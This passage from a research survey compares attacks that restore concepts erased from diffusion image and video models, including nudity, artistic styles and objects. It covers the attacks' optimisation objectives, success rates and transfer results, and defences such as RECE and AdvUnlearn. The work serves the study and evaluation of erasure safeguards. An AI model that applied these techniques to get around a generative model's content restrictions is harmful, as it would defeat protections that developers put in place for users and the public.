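which estimates how much token $j$ would help at position $i$. A single backward pass scores the whole vocabulary at every position. The estimate is rough, because it assumes a small change and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist of tokens. It combines these into candidate prompts, runs each candidate through the text encoder and keeps the best.

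Papers disagree about how to classify the method because it needs gradients from the text encoder but nothing from the part of the model that most developers edit. Deng and colleagues list it with Concept Inversion among white-box attacks, which use a model's gradients or internal signals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) puts it among attacks that don't need the diffusion model.

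MMA-Diffusion searches for text with the same encoding as a name such as "church", which is an odd objective for testing an edited model. Methods such as ESD and UCE train the model or solve for new weights so that it responds differently to that encoding. A perfect match would therefore give the same result as typing the name. When such a prompt succeeds on an edited model, this may be because the match is imperfect, or because the search compares only a summary of the encoding while the denoiser reads one vector per position.

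Yang, Gao and colleagues did not test their prompts on models with edited weights. The only erasure method they used was Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength, which leaves the weights unchanged. On sexual content, 76.73% of their prompts succeeded in at least one of four images, compared with 33.44% of human-written prompts. The rate on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 83.37%, so the safety guidance made little difference.

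MMP-Attack has a similar name and a different purpose. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, add a few tokens to the end of a prompt so that an ordinary, unedited model draws some other object in place of the one the prompt asks for. The method doesn't try to revive erased concepts. Its objective has two targets:

$$\max_{y_a}\;\cos\!\big(\bar c(y_0\oplus y_a),\,u_{\text{image}}\big)+\lambda\cos\!\big(\bar c(y_0\oplus y_a),\,u_{\text{text}}\big).$$

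Here $y_a$ is the added text, $\oplus$ joins it to the original prompt $y_0$, and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. $u_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's encoding of "a photo of" the wanted object, and $u_{\text{image}}$ is its encoding of a reference picture. The gradients pass through CLIP's text encoder, and the image generator isn't used until the end. Adding four tokens was enough to swap the object in more than 81.8% of cases on two open models. The added text often contained words related to the new object, even though the researchers had removed that object's 20 closest synonyms from the vocabulary.

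They included the reference picture because of a finding that is also relevant to Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. They put four subjects (cat, dog, bird and person) into 100 sentence templates and compared the prompts' text encodings. Prompts with the same template often had similar encodings even when their subjects differed, so a prompt for a dog could be closer to one for a cat than to another for a dog. CLIP's encodings of the generated pictures, however, clustered by subject. A search that compares only text encodings may therefore match a prompt's sentence structure but miss its object, which could be one reason for Ring-A-Bell's poor results on churches.

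### P4D: copying the unerased model

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, brought the denoiser into the search. Their method, P4D, runs the original model and the erased model side by side. It uses an ordinary prompt $y_0$ to generate a picture with the original, adds noise to its latent, and looks for a prompt $y$ that makes the erased model predict what the original predicts for $y_0$:

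$$\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c(y_0),t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c(y),t)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $\theta$ are the weights after erasure. Pham and colleagues used much the same idea to learn pseudo-tokens against negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. Hsu and colleagues derived a more general version by requiring that both models be about equally likely to produce the same sequence of latents. This version sums the mismatch over every denoising step.

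P4D searches for real tokens by keeping a continuous vector for each position. At every update, it computes the loss using the vocabulary embedding nearest to each vector, then applies the gradient to the continuous vectors. A single update is usually too small to change any token, but the changes add up until a vector is closer to a different token's embedding. Because the loss is always computed on text that someone could type, no information is lost in a final rounding.

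Chin and colleagues tested P4D on ESD models with cars and French horns erased. They used only prompts where the original model drew the object and the erased model did not. P4D succeeded on a prompt if any of three images showed the object. When it wrote 16 tokens from scratch, it succeeded on 40.42% of the car prompts and 62.62% of the French horn prompts. When it inserted tokens into the existing prompt, the rates were 34.87% and 29.50%.

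In one comparison, textual inversion tokens for nudity learned on the unedited model succeeded in only 11.91% of cases on an ESD model, against about 50% for P4D. This isn't evidence against pseudo-tokens in general, because Concept Inversion runs the search on the erased model itself. Training on the original model does nothing to steer a token away from the region that the edit suppresses, and the token probably acts as one more synonym for the erased name.

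They also found that the search can work better when it ignores the defence. Against the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, P4D succeeded on 25.67% of nudity prompts when the loss included the safety guidance, and on 40.98% when they switched the guidance off for the search and back on for the test. Pham and colleagues had found the opposite for pseudo-tokens, which worked against Safe Latent Diffusion only when the loss included the guidance. The two groups used different losses and measures of success, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

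### UnlearnDiffAtk: fitting one picture

P4D has to run two denoisers. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, removed the second one by treating the erased model as a classifier. Let

$$L(y)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y),t)\big\rVert^2$$

be the erased model's error in predicting the noise in a picture $x$ when it receives the prompt $y$. A low error suggests that the prompt fits the picture. If all candidate prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

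$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-L(y)}}{\sum_j e^{-L(y_j)}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\,L(y)-L(y_j)}}.$$

The attack takes a picture of the erased concept and looks for the prompt that the model considers most probable for it. That means making the last sum as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues simplify it with an upper bound, but there is a shorter way. The factor $e^{L(y)}$ comes out of the sum, and the other prompts contribute only a constant, so the task reduces to

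$$\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y),t)\big\rVert^2.$$

UnlearnDiffAtk uses the textual inversion loss on an erased model but optimizes real text instead of a free vector. *AEGIS* (2026) describes it as building on Concept Inversion.

UnlearnDiffAtk adds three new tokens before an object or style prompt and five before a nudity prompt. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so a prompt for a church still contains the word "church". *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) explains that the search works on the probability simplex, where each position holds a set of weights over the vocabulary that add up to one. Gradient steps change the weights, and the search finally converts them into actual tokens.

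P4D's objective and this one are closer than they look. Let $m$ be the average noise in a noisy latent $z_t$, taken over all pictures that fit the prompt $y_0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y),t)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert m-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y),t)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-m\rVert^2,$$

and the last term does not depend on $y$. A perfectly trained original model would predict exactly $m$ for $y_0$. With enough pictures, both losses would therefore rank prompts in the same order. With a single picture, UnlearnDiffAtk may partly fit details of that picture, while P4D pays for a smoother target by running another network.

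The results are close too. Zhang and colleagues attacked ESD models with 50 prompts for each of four objects. For churches, P4D succeeded on 28 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 30. Over all four objects, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 87 of 200 prompts and P4D on 76. UnlearnDiffAtk had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 31 minutes per prompt compared with P4D's 44. The target picture doesn't have to come from the model under attack. The church model derives from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but pictures from version 2.1 worked as well against it as pictures from 1.4.

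### What each search needs

| Method | What the search changes | Gradients | Images or second model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Inversion | One free vector | Through the erased denoiser and the text encoder | Example pictures of the concept | A pseudo-token |
| Ring-A-Bell | A string of real tokens | None | Prompt pairs, but no images or second model | Text |
| MMA-Diffusion (prompt search) | A string of real tokens | Through the text encoder only | A target prompt, but no images or second model | Text |
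| MMP-Attack | A few tokens after a fixed prompt | Through the text encoder only | One reference picture and CLIP's image encoder | Text |
| P4D | Continuous vectors, rounded at every update | Through the erased denoiser and the text encoder | The unerased model, which also generates the pictures | Text |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Three to five tokens before a fixed prompt | Through the erased denoiser and the text encoder | One target picture | Text |

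Like Concept Inversion, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need the erased model's weights, although anyone can use the prompts they find. *Erased but Exploitable* presents BEAP, an attack that needs less access. A language model writes readable prompts, sends them to the erased model and receives scores for the resulting pictures. A separate text encoder suggests related words, so the attacker doesn't need the target's own encoder.

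### Success and speed on the same models

Chen and colleagues compared UnlearnDiffAtk, Concept Inversion and their own SubAttack, which builds pseudo-tokens from real words, on a common set of prompts. Their church test has 900 pairs of a prompt and a random seed. These are the results for ESD, with each method's average running time per pair:

| Attack | Churches recovered (%) | Seconds per pair | What the attack learns |
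|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.33 | not applicable | Nothing |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.74 | 906.6 | A new prompt for every pair |
| Concept Inversion | 82.00 | 11.4 | One token for all pairs |
| SubAttack | 91.33 | 54.2 | Five tokens for all pairs |

The large differences in time come mostly from reuse. If learning takes $T_{\text{learn}}$ seconds, each application takes $T_{\text{apply}}$ seconds and the attacker uses the result $N$ times, the average is

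$$T_{\text{average}}=\frac{T_{\text{learn}}}{N}+T_{\text{apply}}.$$

In a separate timing test on an ESD model with nudity erased, Concept Inversion took 656 seconds to learn its token, or 0.73 seconds per pair when spread over 900 prompt-seed pairs. Nearly all the remaining time goes into generating a picture. SubAttack took 2,551 seconds to learn five tokens, or 2.83 seconds per pair, but it then generates five pictures per pair, one with each token. UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search for each pair and stops early only if it succeeds. Of five timed runs, two succeeded within 384 seconds, and three failed after using the whole budget of more than 1,300 seconds.

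At the average timings, 900 pairs would take under three hours with Concept Inversion, about 14 hours with SubAttack and more than nine days with UnlearnDiffAtk. The gap is far smaller for an attacker who wants a single picture, which would take about 11 minutes with Concept Inversion, about 15 with UnlearnDiffAtk and over 40 with SubAttack. SubAttack would become faster than UnlearnDiffAtk only from the third picture on.

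The success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk may be unreliable. No whole number of successes out of 900 gives 51.74%, so that test probably covered fewer pairs. On the Forget-Me-Not church model, UnlearnDiffAtk scored 35.33%, below the 51.56% for plain prompts. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96% for the same method and object. Something may have gone wrong when Chen and colleagues reran the attack, at least on that model.

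Concept Inversion outperforms UnlearnDiffAtk less consistently on other erased models than on ESD. Chen and colleagues tested three concepts on four kinds of erased model. Concept Inversion did better in seven of the twelve cases, including all three on ESD, and UnlearnDiffAtk did better in the other five. For Van Gogh's style on a UCE model, for instance, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 100% and Concept Inversion 95.67%.

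These comparisons change two things at once. Concept Inversion has a free vector, but a single token must serve every prompt and seed. UnlearnDiffAtk is limited to real tokens, but it can tailor them to each case. Chin and colleagues ran a test that separates the two, by repeating P4D's search for each prompt without the rounding. They also tried random tokens with no search at all:

| Tokens used on ESD | Car (%) | French horn (%) |
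|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 4.68 | 0.50 |
| 16 free vectors | 33.73 | 25.02 |
| 16 real tokens (P4D) | 40.42 | 62.62 |
| Random tokens inserted into the prompt | 22.71 | 18.85 |
| Free vectors inserted into the prompt | 41.54 | 30.14 |
| Real tokens inserted into the prompt (P4D) | 34.87 | 29.50 |

Free vectors had no consistent advantage here, and for French horns they did much worse when the search produced all 16 tokens. Since free vectors include every real token, the search must have failed to find the best ones, possibly because 16 free vectors contain 12,288 adjustable numbers, which is a lot to fit to one picture. Rounding may also help by keeping the search close to inputs the model can handle. Concept Inversion fits a single vector to as many as 30 pictures, which may contribute as much to its strong results as the freedom to leave the vocabulary. Inserting random tokens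 brought back more than a fifth of the cars, so P4D's 34.87% overstates what its optimisation added.

A prompt found on one model can be typed into another, but it may not work there. When Chen and colleagues moved UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts from the ESD church model to the UCE one, the prompts worked in 13.33% of cases, far less often than Concept Inversion's transferred pseudo-token. P4D's nudity prompts transferred better. Those that worked on ESD also worked in 62% to 97% of cases on models protected by negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion, but these defenses leave the weights unedited, so they present a different obstacle.

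## Erased models with other text encoders, and video models

Nearly all the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models, which encode prompts with CLIP and pass them to a U-Net through cross-attention. Newer image and video models use a transformer as the denoiser, and many of them encode prompts with T5, a text encoder that Google trained on text alone. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes concept erasure on T5-based image models as largely unexplored. Attacks on these models give some idea of which results carry over, but the most direct evidence on learned tokens comes from video models.

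### How Flux reads a prompt

Flux.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, is an image transformer with 12 billion parameters. It still works on compressed latents, but it predicts a velocity, the direction from the picture towards the noise:

$$z_s=(1-s)\,z_0+s\,\epsilon,\qquad u=\frac{dz_s}{ds}=\epsilon-z_0.$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. Textual inversion adapts easily to this, because the search only needs a new target:

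$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u_\theta(z_s,c(y,v),s)-(\epsilon-z_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

The prompt enters Flux quite differently. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, describe two frozen text encoders with unequal roles. CLIP supplies one coarse summary vector, which joins the timestep information that adjusts the layers. T5 supplies a vector for each token, and these vectors join the image patches in one long sequence. Flux has no separate cross-attention, so text and image share the same attention operation:

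$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}Q_{\text{text}}\\Q_{\text{image}}\end{bmatrix},\quad K=\begin{bmatrix}K_{\text{text}}\\K_{\text{image}}\end{bmatrix},\quad V=\begin{bmatrix}V_{\text{text}}\\V_{\text{image}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

An image patch can still attend to the position of "church", much as in Stable Diffusion. But in Flux the text positions have queries too, so their vectors change from block to block as they take in information from the image. UCE's formula requires every edited matrix to act on the text encoder's fixed output, which is no longer the case after Flux's first block. This may be why UCE badly distorted Flux's images, which led Jiang and colleagues to leave it out of their tests.

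Jiang and colleagues report that optimising CLIP embeddings has a negligible effect on Flux's output, so a pseudo-token for Flux would have to go into T5's embedding table. A T5 token embedding has 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for CLIP, which makes the search space larger. Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP-family text encoders and one T5 encoder, and a pseudo-token there might need a row in each encoder's embedding table.

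The problem of overlong vectors could also recur. For a text encoder that normalises its input before each block, Kim and colleagues proved that the encoder can turn a token embedding $x$ by at most

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{\lVert x\rVert-S},$$

where $S$ adds up the largest change that each block can make and $\lVert x\rVert$ is greater than $S$. The bound shrinks as the token gets longer. T5 normalises in this way, but it handles position inside the attention layers instead of adding a position vector to the embedding, so a long token should not lose track of its place in the sentence as it does in CLIP.

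### Ring-A-Bell and T5

Jiang and colleagues tried existing attacks on erased Flux models and concluded that methods built on CLIP embeddings transfer badly. Their main example is Ring-A-Bell, which adds an averaged concept direction to a prompt's encoding and looks for text that matches the result. They computed this direction for nudity from 50 prompt pairs and looked up the nearest words in each encoder's vocabulary. CLIP's nearest words were all closely related to nudity, while T5's were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline".

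They attribute the difference to training. CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures, so its encodings are organised around visible things. T5 was trained on text, and its vector for a word depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, had the same difficulty when designing an erasure method for Flux. They could not rely on T5 similarity to choose which concepts to preserve, so they used a language model to choose them.

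The nearest-word test is only indirect evidence about Ring-A-Bell, because Ring-A-Bell searches for whole strings rather than single words. Another of Jiang and colleagues' observations fits their explanation poorly. When they shuffled the words of a prompt about a red car on a mountain highway, Flux still drew the car, the mountain and the highway. Shuffling destroys the sentence's meaning but keeps its words, so the result suggests that Flux gets a good deal of information from individual words.

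Their attack results are also mixed. Across seven erased Flux models, the average nudity rate was 25.9% without an attack, 23.7% with Ring-A-Bell and 79.6% with UnlearnDiffAtk. However, a version of Ring-A-Bell that combines several settings worked for everyday objects such as cars. On a model edited with EraseAnything, the first erasure method designed for Flux, it raised the detection rate from 25.4% to 56.8%, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised it to 92.8%.

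Gradient-based search therefore still works through T5, but it is slow. T5's output can contain 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers, nearly 18 times as many as CLIP's, and optimising one prompt took over 20 minutes. UnlearnDiffAtk also produced some corrupted images. Its success suggests that pseudo-tokens may work too, because they are learned with the same kind of gradient, but Jiang and colleagues did not include Concept Inversion in their comparison.

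### Attacks that change Flux's weights

In Jiang and colleagues' attention maps, erased Flux models had less attention on the positions of the concept's words. Their own attack, ReFlux, trains a small adapter to restore that attention, with further loss terms that keep it stable and preserve the rest of the picture. The adapter changes the text-side query and key projections in the first 19 blocks.

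While the adapter is active, the model computes with $W+\Delta W$ instead of $W$. This counts as changing the weights, even though the original file can stay untouched and a user can remove the adapter. The adapter takes up only 3.57 megabytes, but Pham and colleagues' rules still exclude such a change.

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, edit the erased model's parameters openly. They train it towards a target computed by the original, unerased model:

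$$f_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;f_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)+\eta\left[f_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-f_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

The prediction $f$ is noise for Stable Diffusion and velocity for Flux, so the same objective works for both. The objective is the ESD training target with the sign of $\eta$ reversed. At $\eta=1$ the erased model learns to copy the original, and the default of 3 pushes it further towards the concept.

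On models edited with ESD, the detection rate for everyday things rose from 10% to 51% on Flux and from 1% to 56% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training took about five minutes on Flux and two and a half minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Someone who has the original model and can edit the erased one can therefore reverse the erasure quickly. The results are weak evidence of what the erased model retained, because the original model supplies the missing predictions during training. Tae and colleagues treat attacks that leave the parameters unchanged as a different threat model.

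Their experiments also cast doubt on the earlier Flux results. Both groups tested Picasso's style with 50 prompts and a 129-class style classifier, and counted an image as a success if Picasso was among the top three predictions:

| Attack on erased Flux | ESD, Jiang and colleagues (%) | ESD, Tae and colleagues (%) | EraseAnything, Jiang and colleagues (%) | EraseAnything, Tae and colleagues (%) |
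|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| P4D | 84 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 82 | 24 | 62 | 68 |
| ReFlux | 90 | 6 | 74 | 16 |
| Concept Score Relearning | not tested | 44 | not tested | 90 |

The two studies' rates without an attack agree well, so the detector is unlikely to explain why their attack results differ. Ring-A-Bell had no benefit in one study and worked well in the other, while ReFlux was the best attack in one and barely helped or did harm in the other. Each group trained its own erased models and adapted attacks written for Stable Diffusion. Either step could explain the difference, so it is still unclear whether T5 defeats Ring-A-Bell.

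### Pseudo-tokens in video models

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, ran a version of Concept Inversion on erased video models. Most of their experiments test learned tokens on CogVideoX, an open model whose design is closer to Flux because it has a T5 encoder and joint attention over text and video. They examined three erasure methods: a negative prompt; SAFREE, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings and the sampling process; and T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the weights.

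PROBE normally learns five pseudo-tokens, starting from the embedding of the concept's name. For each object, it trains on 20 clips generated by the unerased model. All frames share the same learned vectors, and all model weights stay frozen, on the premise that anything recovered must then come from those weights. Learning the tokens for one object on CogVideoX-2B, the smaller version, takes about three hours on a data-centre GPU.

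Xie and colleagues write that the method needs "only forward access" to the text encoder and denoiser. But their algorithm updates the tokens by gradient descent, so as written it needs backpropagation through both networks. Optimizing the tokens with forward passes alone might also work, as it does for ordinary textual inversion, but they do not test this.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat z_0-z_0\rVert^2.$$

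$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual denoising loss. The second term, latent alignment, compares the clean latent $\hat z_0$ implied by the model's prediction with the latent of the reference clip. Xie and colleagues added it to penalise tokens that produce only things that accompany the concept. For example, a token trained on clips of dogs might reduce the denoising error by producing grass and leashes without a dog.

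The algebra suggests a simpler explanation for any benefit. CogVideoX predicts the velocity $u=\alpha_t\epsilon-\sigma_t z_0$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise in $z_t$, and $\alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$. The clean latent is then $z_0=\alpha_t z_t-\sigma_t u$, and replacing $u$ with the prediction $\hat u$ gives $\hat z_0$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\lVert\hat z_0-z_0\rVert^2=\sigma_t^2\,\lVert\hat u-u\rVert^2.$$

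The alignment term is therefore the same prediction error with more weight on noisy steps. If the first term also measures velocity error, the total weight is $1+\lambda\sigma_t^2$, so with the default $\lambda=1$ the noisiest steps count about twice as much as the cleanest. The supplement to *PROBE* also notes that the two gradients differ only by a scale factor. The extra weight could still favour the dog over the grass, since *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes noisy steps as setting a video's structure and later steps as refining its texture, but it gives the loss no new way to identify a dog.

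On CogVideoX-2B, adding the term raised recovery against T2VUnlearning by 1.76 percentage points for objects and 6.74 for nudity. On HunyuanVideo, another video model, it reduced the nudity rate after the attack from 27.78% to 20.45%. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to the two losses pulling in opposite directions, because HunyuanVideo was trained to imitate guidance. But the identity above holds for any prediction $\hat u$, so the gradients at a given step cannot oppose each other. The change in weighting, or chance, is a more likely cause.

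### How much came back in video

For objects on CogVideoX-2B, Xie and colleagues used the same ten classes as Pham and colleagues. The last column gives the recovered share of the accuracy that erasure had removed:

| Erasure method | By name (%) | With pseudo-tokens (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.23 | not tested | not applicable |
| Negative prompt | 25.03 | 35.00 | 32 |
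| SAFREE | 14.51 | 19.50 | 12 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.44 | 10.32 | 6 |

This is far less than in Stable Diffusion, where Concept Inversion recovered about 62% of the lost accuracy on the five methods that edit weights. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between objects. Under a negative prompt, accuracy for petrol pumps rose from 21.18% to 59.12%. Under T2VUnlearning, accuracy for parachutes rose from 8.82% to 16.76%, but garbage trucks and chain saws stayed at zero.

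The average gain of 2.88 points against T2VUnlearning is too small to be convincing. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/340, which would fit 20 test clips of 17 frames for each object. In that case, the gain equals the number of frames in about six of 200 clips. Xie and colleagues also changed the number of pseudo-tokens for some objects, which may have favoured the attack.

Human raters did not confirm the gain. Their average score for the presence of the object fell from 0.695 to 0.515 after the attack on T2VUnlearning, and from 1.215 to 0.835 with a negative prompt. It rose only with SAFREE, from 0.660 to 0.790. Xie and colleagues correctly point out that automatic measures and human judgement often diverge, but when the automatic gain is this small, the human ratings are a serious objection.

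Results for nudity were stronger. On CogVideoX-2B, the learned tokens brought the nudity rate back to the unerased level of about 56% against both a negative prompt and SAFREE. Against T2VUnlearning, they raised it from 19.63% to 28.90%, while P4D's typed prompts reached only 20.45%. The result depended heavily on where the search started, and a search from random vectors ended at 19.43%, no better than no attack. A low rate may therefore be due to a poor search as much as to successful erasure.

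T2VUnlearning's resistance may also come partly from damage to the video, since Fan and colleagues found that it often removes or degrades the main subject along with the target. Its strength varies between experiments too. When Li and colleagues erased 16 concepts at once from a different video model, Wan2.1, T2VUnlearning reduced average object accuracy only from 77.8% to 65.7%. Image methods did little better, with UCE leaving 71.6% and ESD-u 63.5%. At these accuracies, typing the object's name usually still produces it, so an attacker has little need for a pseudo-token.

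Other evaluations of video erasure rely on typed prompts. *VideoEraser* (2025) used four prompt attacks for explicit content but only Ring-A-Bell for other concepts, because no other attacks were available. Li and colleagues tested the same four attacks on nudity. Ring-A-Bell's prompts had the highest success rate on unedited Wan2.1, at 93.26%, although that model's text encoder belongs to the T5 family. Li and colleagues' erasure method reduced the rate to 21.63%.

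### Concepts that return in some frames

An erased object can reappear only briefly in a video. In one form of this, which Xie and colleagues call temporal re-emergence, the concept is absent from early frames and gradually returns in later ones. They suggest that traces of the concept spread through the attention that connects frames, but they do not test this.

Their curves show concepts returning more clearly than they show a build-up over time. With a negative prompt or SAFREE, the parachute flickered even before the attack, and the learned tokens produced peaks in early and middle frames, around 3, 9 and 11 of 17. Under T2VUnlearning, the curve stayed flat near zero. Nudity scores rose gradually but only slightly across frames with the two sampling methods. With a negative prompt, they averaged about 0.3 and typically varied by about 0.01 between frames.

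Li and colleagues found separate evidence that concepts return in individual frames, using ordinary prompts. They measure the difference between the worst frame and the average:

$$\text{Gap}=\max_f s(f)-\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}s(f),$$

where $s(f)$ is the detector's confidence that frame $f$ shows the concept and $F$ is the number of frames. When they removed the part of their method that adapts to each frame, average object accuracy hardly changed, moving from 4.9% to 4.2%. The gap rose from 2.7 to 8.5 points. A noisy detector will produce some gap in any clip, so the increase is more informative than either value alone. It also means that a low average success rate can coexist with an object that is plainly visible for part of a clip.

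### Transfer between video models and a failed recovery

Learned tokens transferred poorly between model families. For nudity under T2VUnlearning, tokens from CogVideoX-2B gave a rate of 15.80% on Wan2.2-5B, below the 18.64% without them. Tokens from Wan2.2-5B gave 11.00% on CogVideoX-5B, compared with 11.12% without them. The two families have separately trained text encoders, so the same embedding may not have the same meaning in both. Even within the CogVideoX family, tokens from the smaller model raised the rate on the larger one only from 11.12% to 12.92%.

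Tokens transferred much better between erasure methods on the same model. Tokens learned against T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B raised the nudity rate under a negative prompt from 42.82% to 60.02%, slightly above the 56.16% reached with tokens learned against the negative prompt itself. This resembles the transfer from ESD to UCE in Stable Diffusion.

Recovery failed in one test on a person's likeness. Xie and colleagues used T2VUnlearning to erase two politicians and measured facial similarity with a face-recognition network. On CogVideoX-5B, similarity to Donald Trump fell from 0.6233 to 0.1232 after erasure, and to −0.0066 with the learned tokens. Similarity to Barack Obama fell from 0.6548 to 0.0600 after erasure and recovered only to 0.0945 with the tokens. Xie and colleagues conclude that too little of Trump's likeness remained to guide the search. But similarity to Trump was lower with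 the learned tokens than without them, so the search may have reduced the loss by reproducing other parts of the clips, such as clothing or background, which the alignment term was meant to prevent.

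## Defences that train against learned tokens or block them

A defence has to hold against tokens that attackers learn after the developer publishes the model. Entering a token learned before the defence was applied is a weak test, because the defence may have disabled that token and left others usable. Adaptive re-testing repeats the whole token search on the defended model, with any steps the defence adds to the text encoder or sampler in place.

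Testing a model with a token learned on another model can give very different results from testing it with a token learned on the model itself. For instance, Chen and colleagues moved a Van Gogh token from an ESD model to a UCE model, where it did far worse than one learned on the UCE model. Sometimes the search for a token also needs a new objective, as Pham and colleagues found with negative prompts.

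### RECE: solving for the vector and erasing it

RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, starts from a UCE edit and computes the vector that best restores the concept's old keys and values. In practice it adds a penalty on the vector's length to the formula given earlier:

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c.$$

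RECE then applies UCE's formula again to erase $c'$, so that it leads to a harmless substitute. It computes a new $c'$ for the edited model and repeats. The penalty on the length of $c'$ limits the damage to other concepts, since erasing a vector of length zero would change nothing. Without the penalty, the model had trouble drawing unrelated things.

Gong and colleagues ran three rounds of RECE for nudity and one for artistic styles. In a longer run on nudity, the first three derived vectors still produced the concept, but the later ones did not. This was a form of adaptive re-testing because each check used a newly computed vector, but the only attack tested was RECE's own formula.

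The two-dimensional example shows how a concept can survive that check. After the milder edit, the vector $(5,-4)$ still gave a perfect church. Suppose the developer now erases this vector too, by sending it to "field" with the same penalty of $1/4$ on changes to the matrix. The new matrix is

$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.079&0.097\\0.921&0.903\end{pmatrix}.$$

Replaying $(5,-4)$ now gives a field with 0.6% of a church. But the matrix still has an inverse, so a new search can find $(-49.7,\,50.7)$, which gives a perfect church again. This vector is about 11 times as long as the first, and RECE's formula misses it because it penalises length. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula returns a short vector that gives only 1% of a church, so the developer might conclude that the church is gone. The second edit has also damaged the prompt "field", which now gives nearly 10% of a church.

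Gong and colleagues tested RECE against three attacks that produce typed prompts. On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 65.49% of cases against RECE and 79.58% against UCE, while Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 13.38% against RECE and 33.10% against UCE. Newly learned tokens were a much harder test. Chen and colleagues ran SubAttack, which builds tokens from real words, on models with churches erased. It succeeded in 80.33% of cases against RECE and 82.67% against UCE, so RECE's extra rounds made almost no difference.

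RECE's edit takes 3.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.23% of the denoiser's weights. Editing time may grow with the number of concepts, since *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measured 24 minutes for erasing ten. That paper also found that RECE resisted Ring-A-Bell slightly better than the paper's own method but harmed general concepts more.

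### AdvUnlearn: adversarial training of the text encoder

Other defences borrow adversarial training from image classification, where developers repeatedly look for inputs that fool the current model and then train the model on them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied it to concept erasure with a method called AdvUnlearn. Each round begins with an attack. AdvUnlearn places a free vector in front of the concept's name and adjusts it until the erased model predicts what the original model would predict for the name alone. This is P4D's objective without the restriction to real tokens. The method then updates the erased model to reduce

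$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\big\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the ESD loss with the attacking prompt $c_{\text{adv}}$ in place of the concept's name. The second term keeps the model close to the original on 243 harmless prompts $\tilde c$, such as "a photo of" an unrelated object. A language model had removed prompts related to the erased concept.

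The second term is there because adversarial training alone damaged the images. On nudity, combining ESD with the attack reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.24% to 43.48%, but the image error (FID) rose from 18.18 to 26.48. Adding the harmless prompts lowered the error to 19.88 but raised the success rate to 64.79%.

AdvUnlearn achieved a better balance by training the text encoder instead of the denoiser. The success rate fell to 21.13%, with an image error of 19.34. The text encoder is also smaller, so training should converge faster, and other models can reuse it. When Zhang and colleagues put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training, the rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, a less closely related model, the rate fell only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

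This convenience is a drawback when the weights are published, because AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unedited and anyone can put the original public text encoder back. Pham and colleagues' rules would exclude this swap because it changes the model, but it is easier than learning a token. Farashah and colleagues' newer method, TEA, also trains the text encoder. It pushes encodings of the concept across a boundary learned from safe prompts, rather than tying them to one particular substitute as UCE does.

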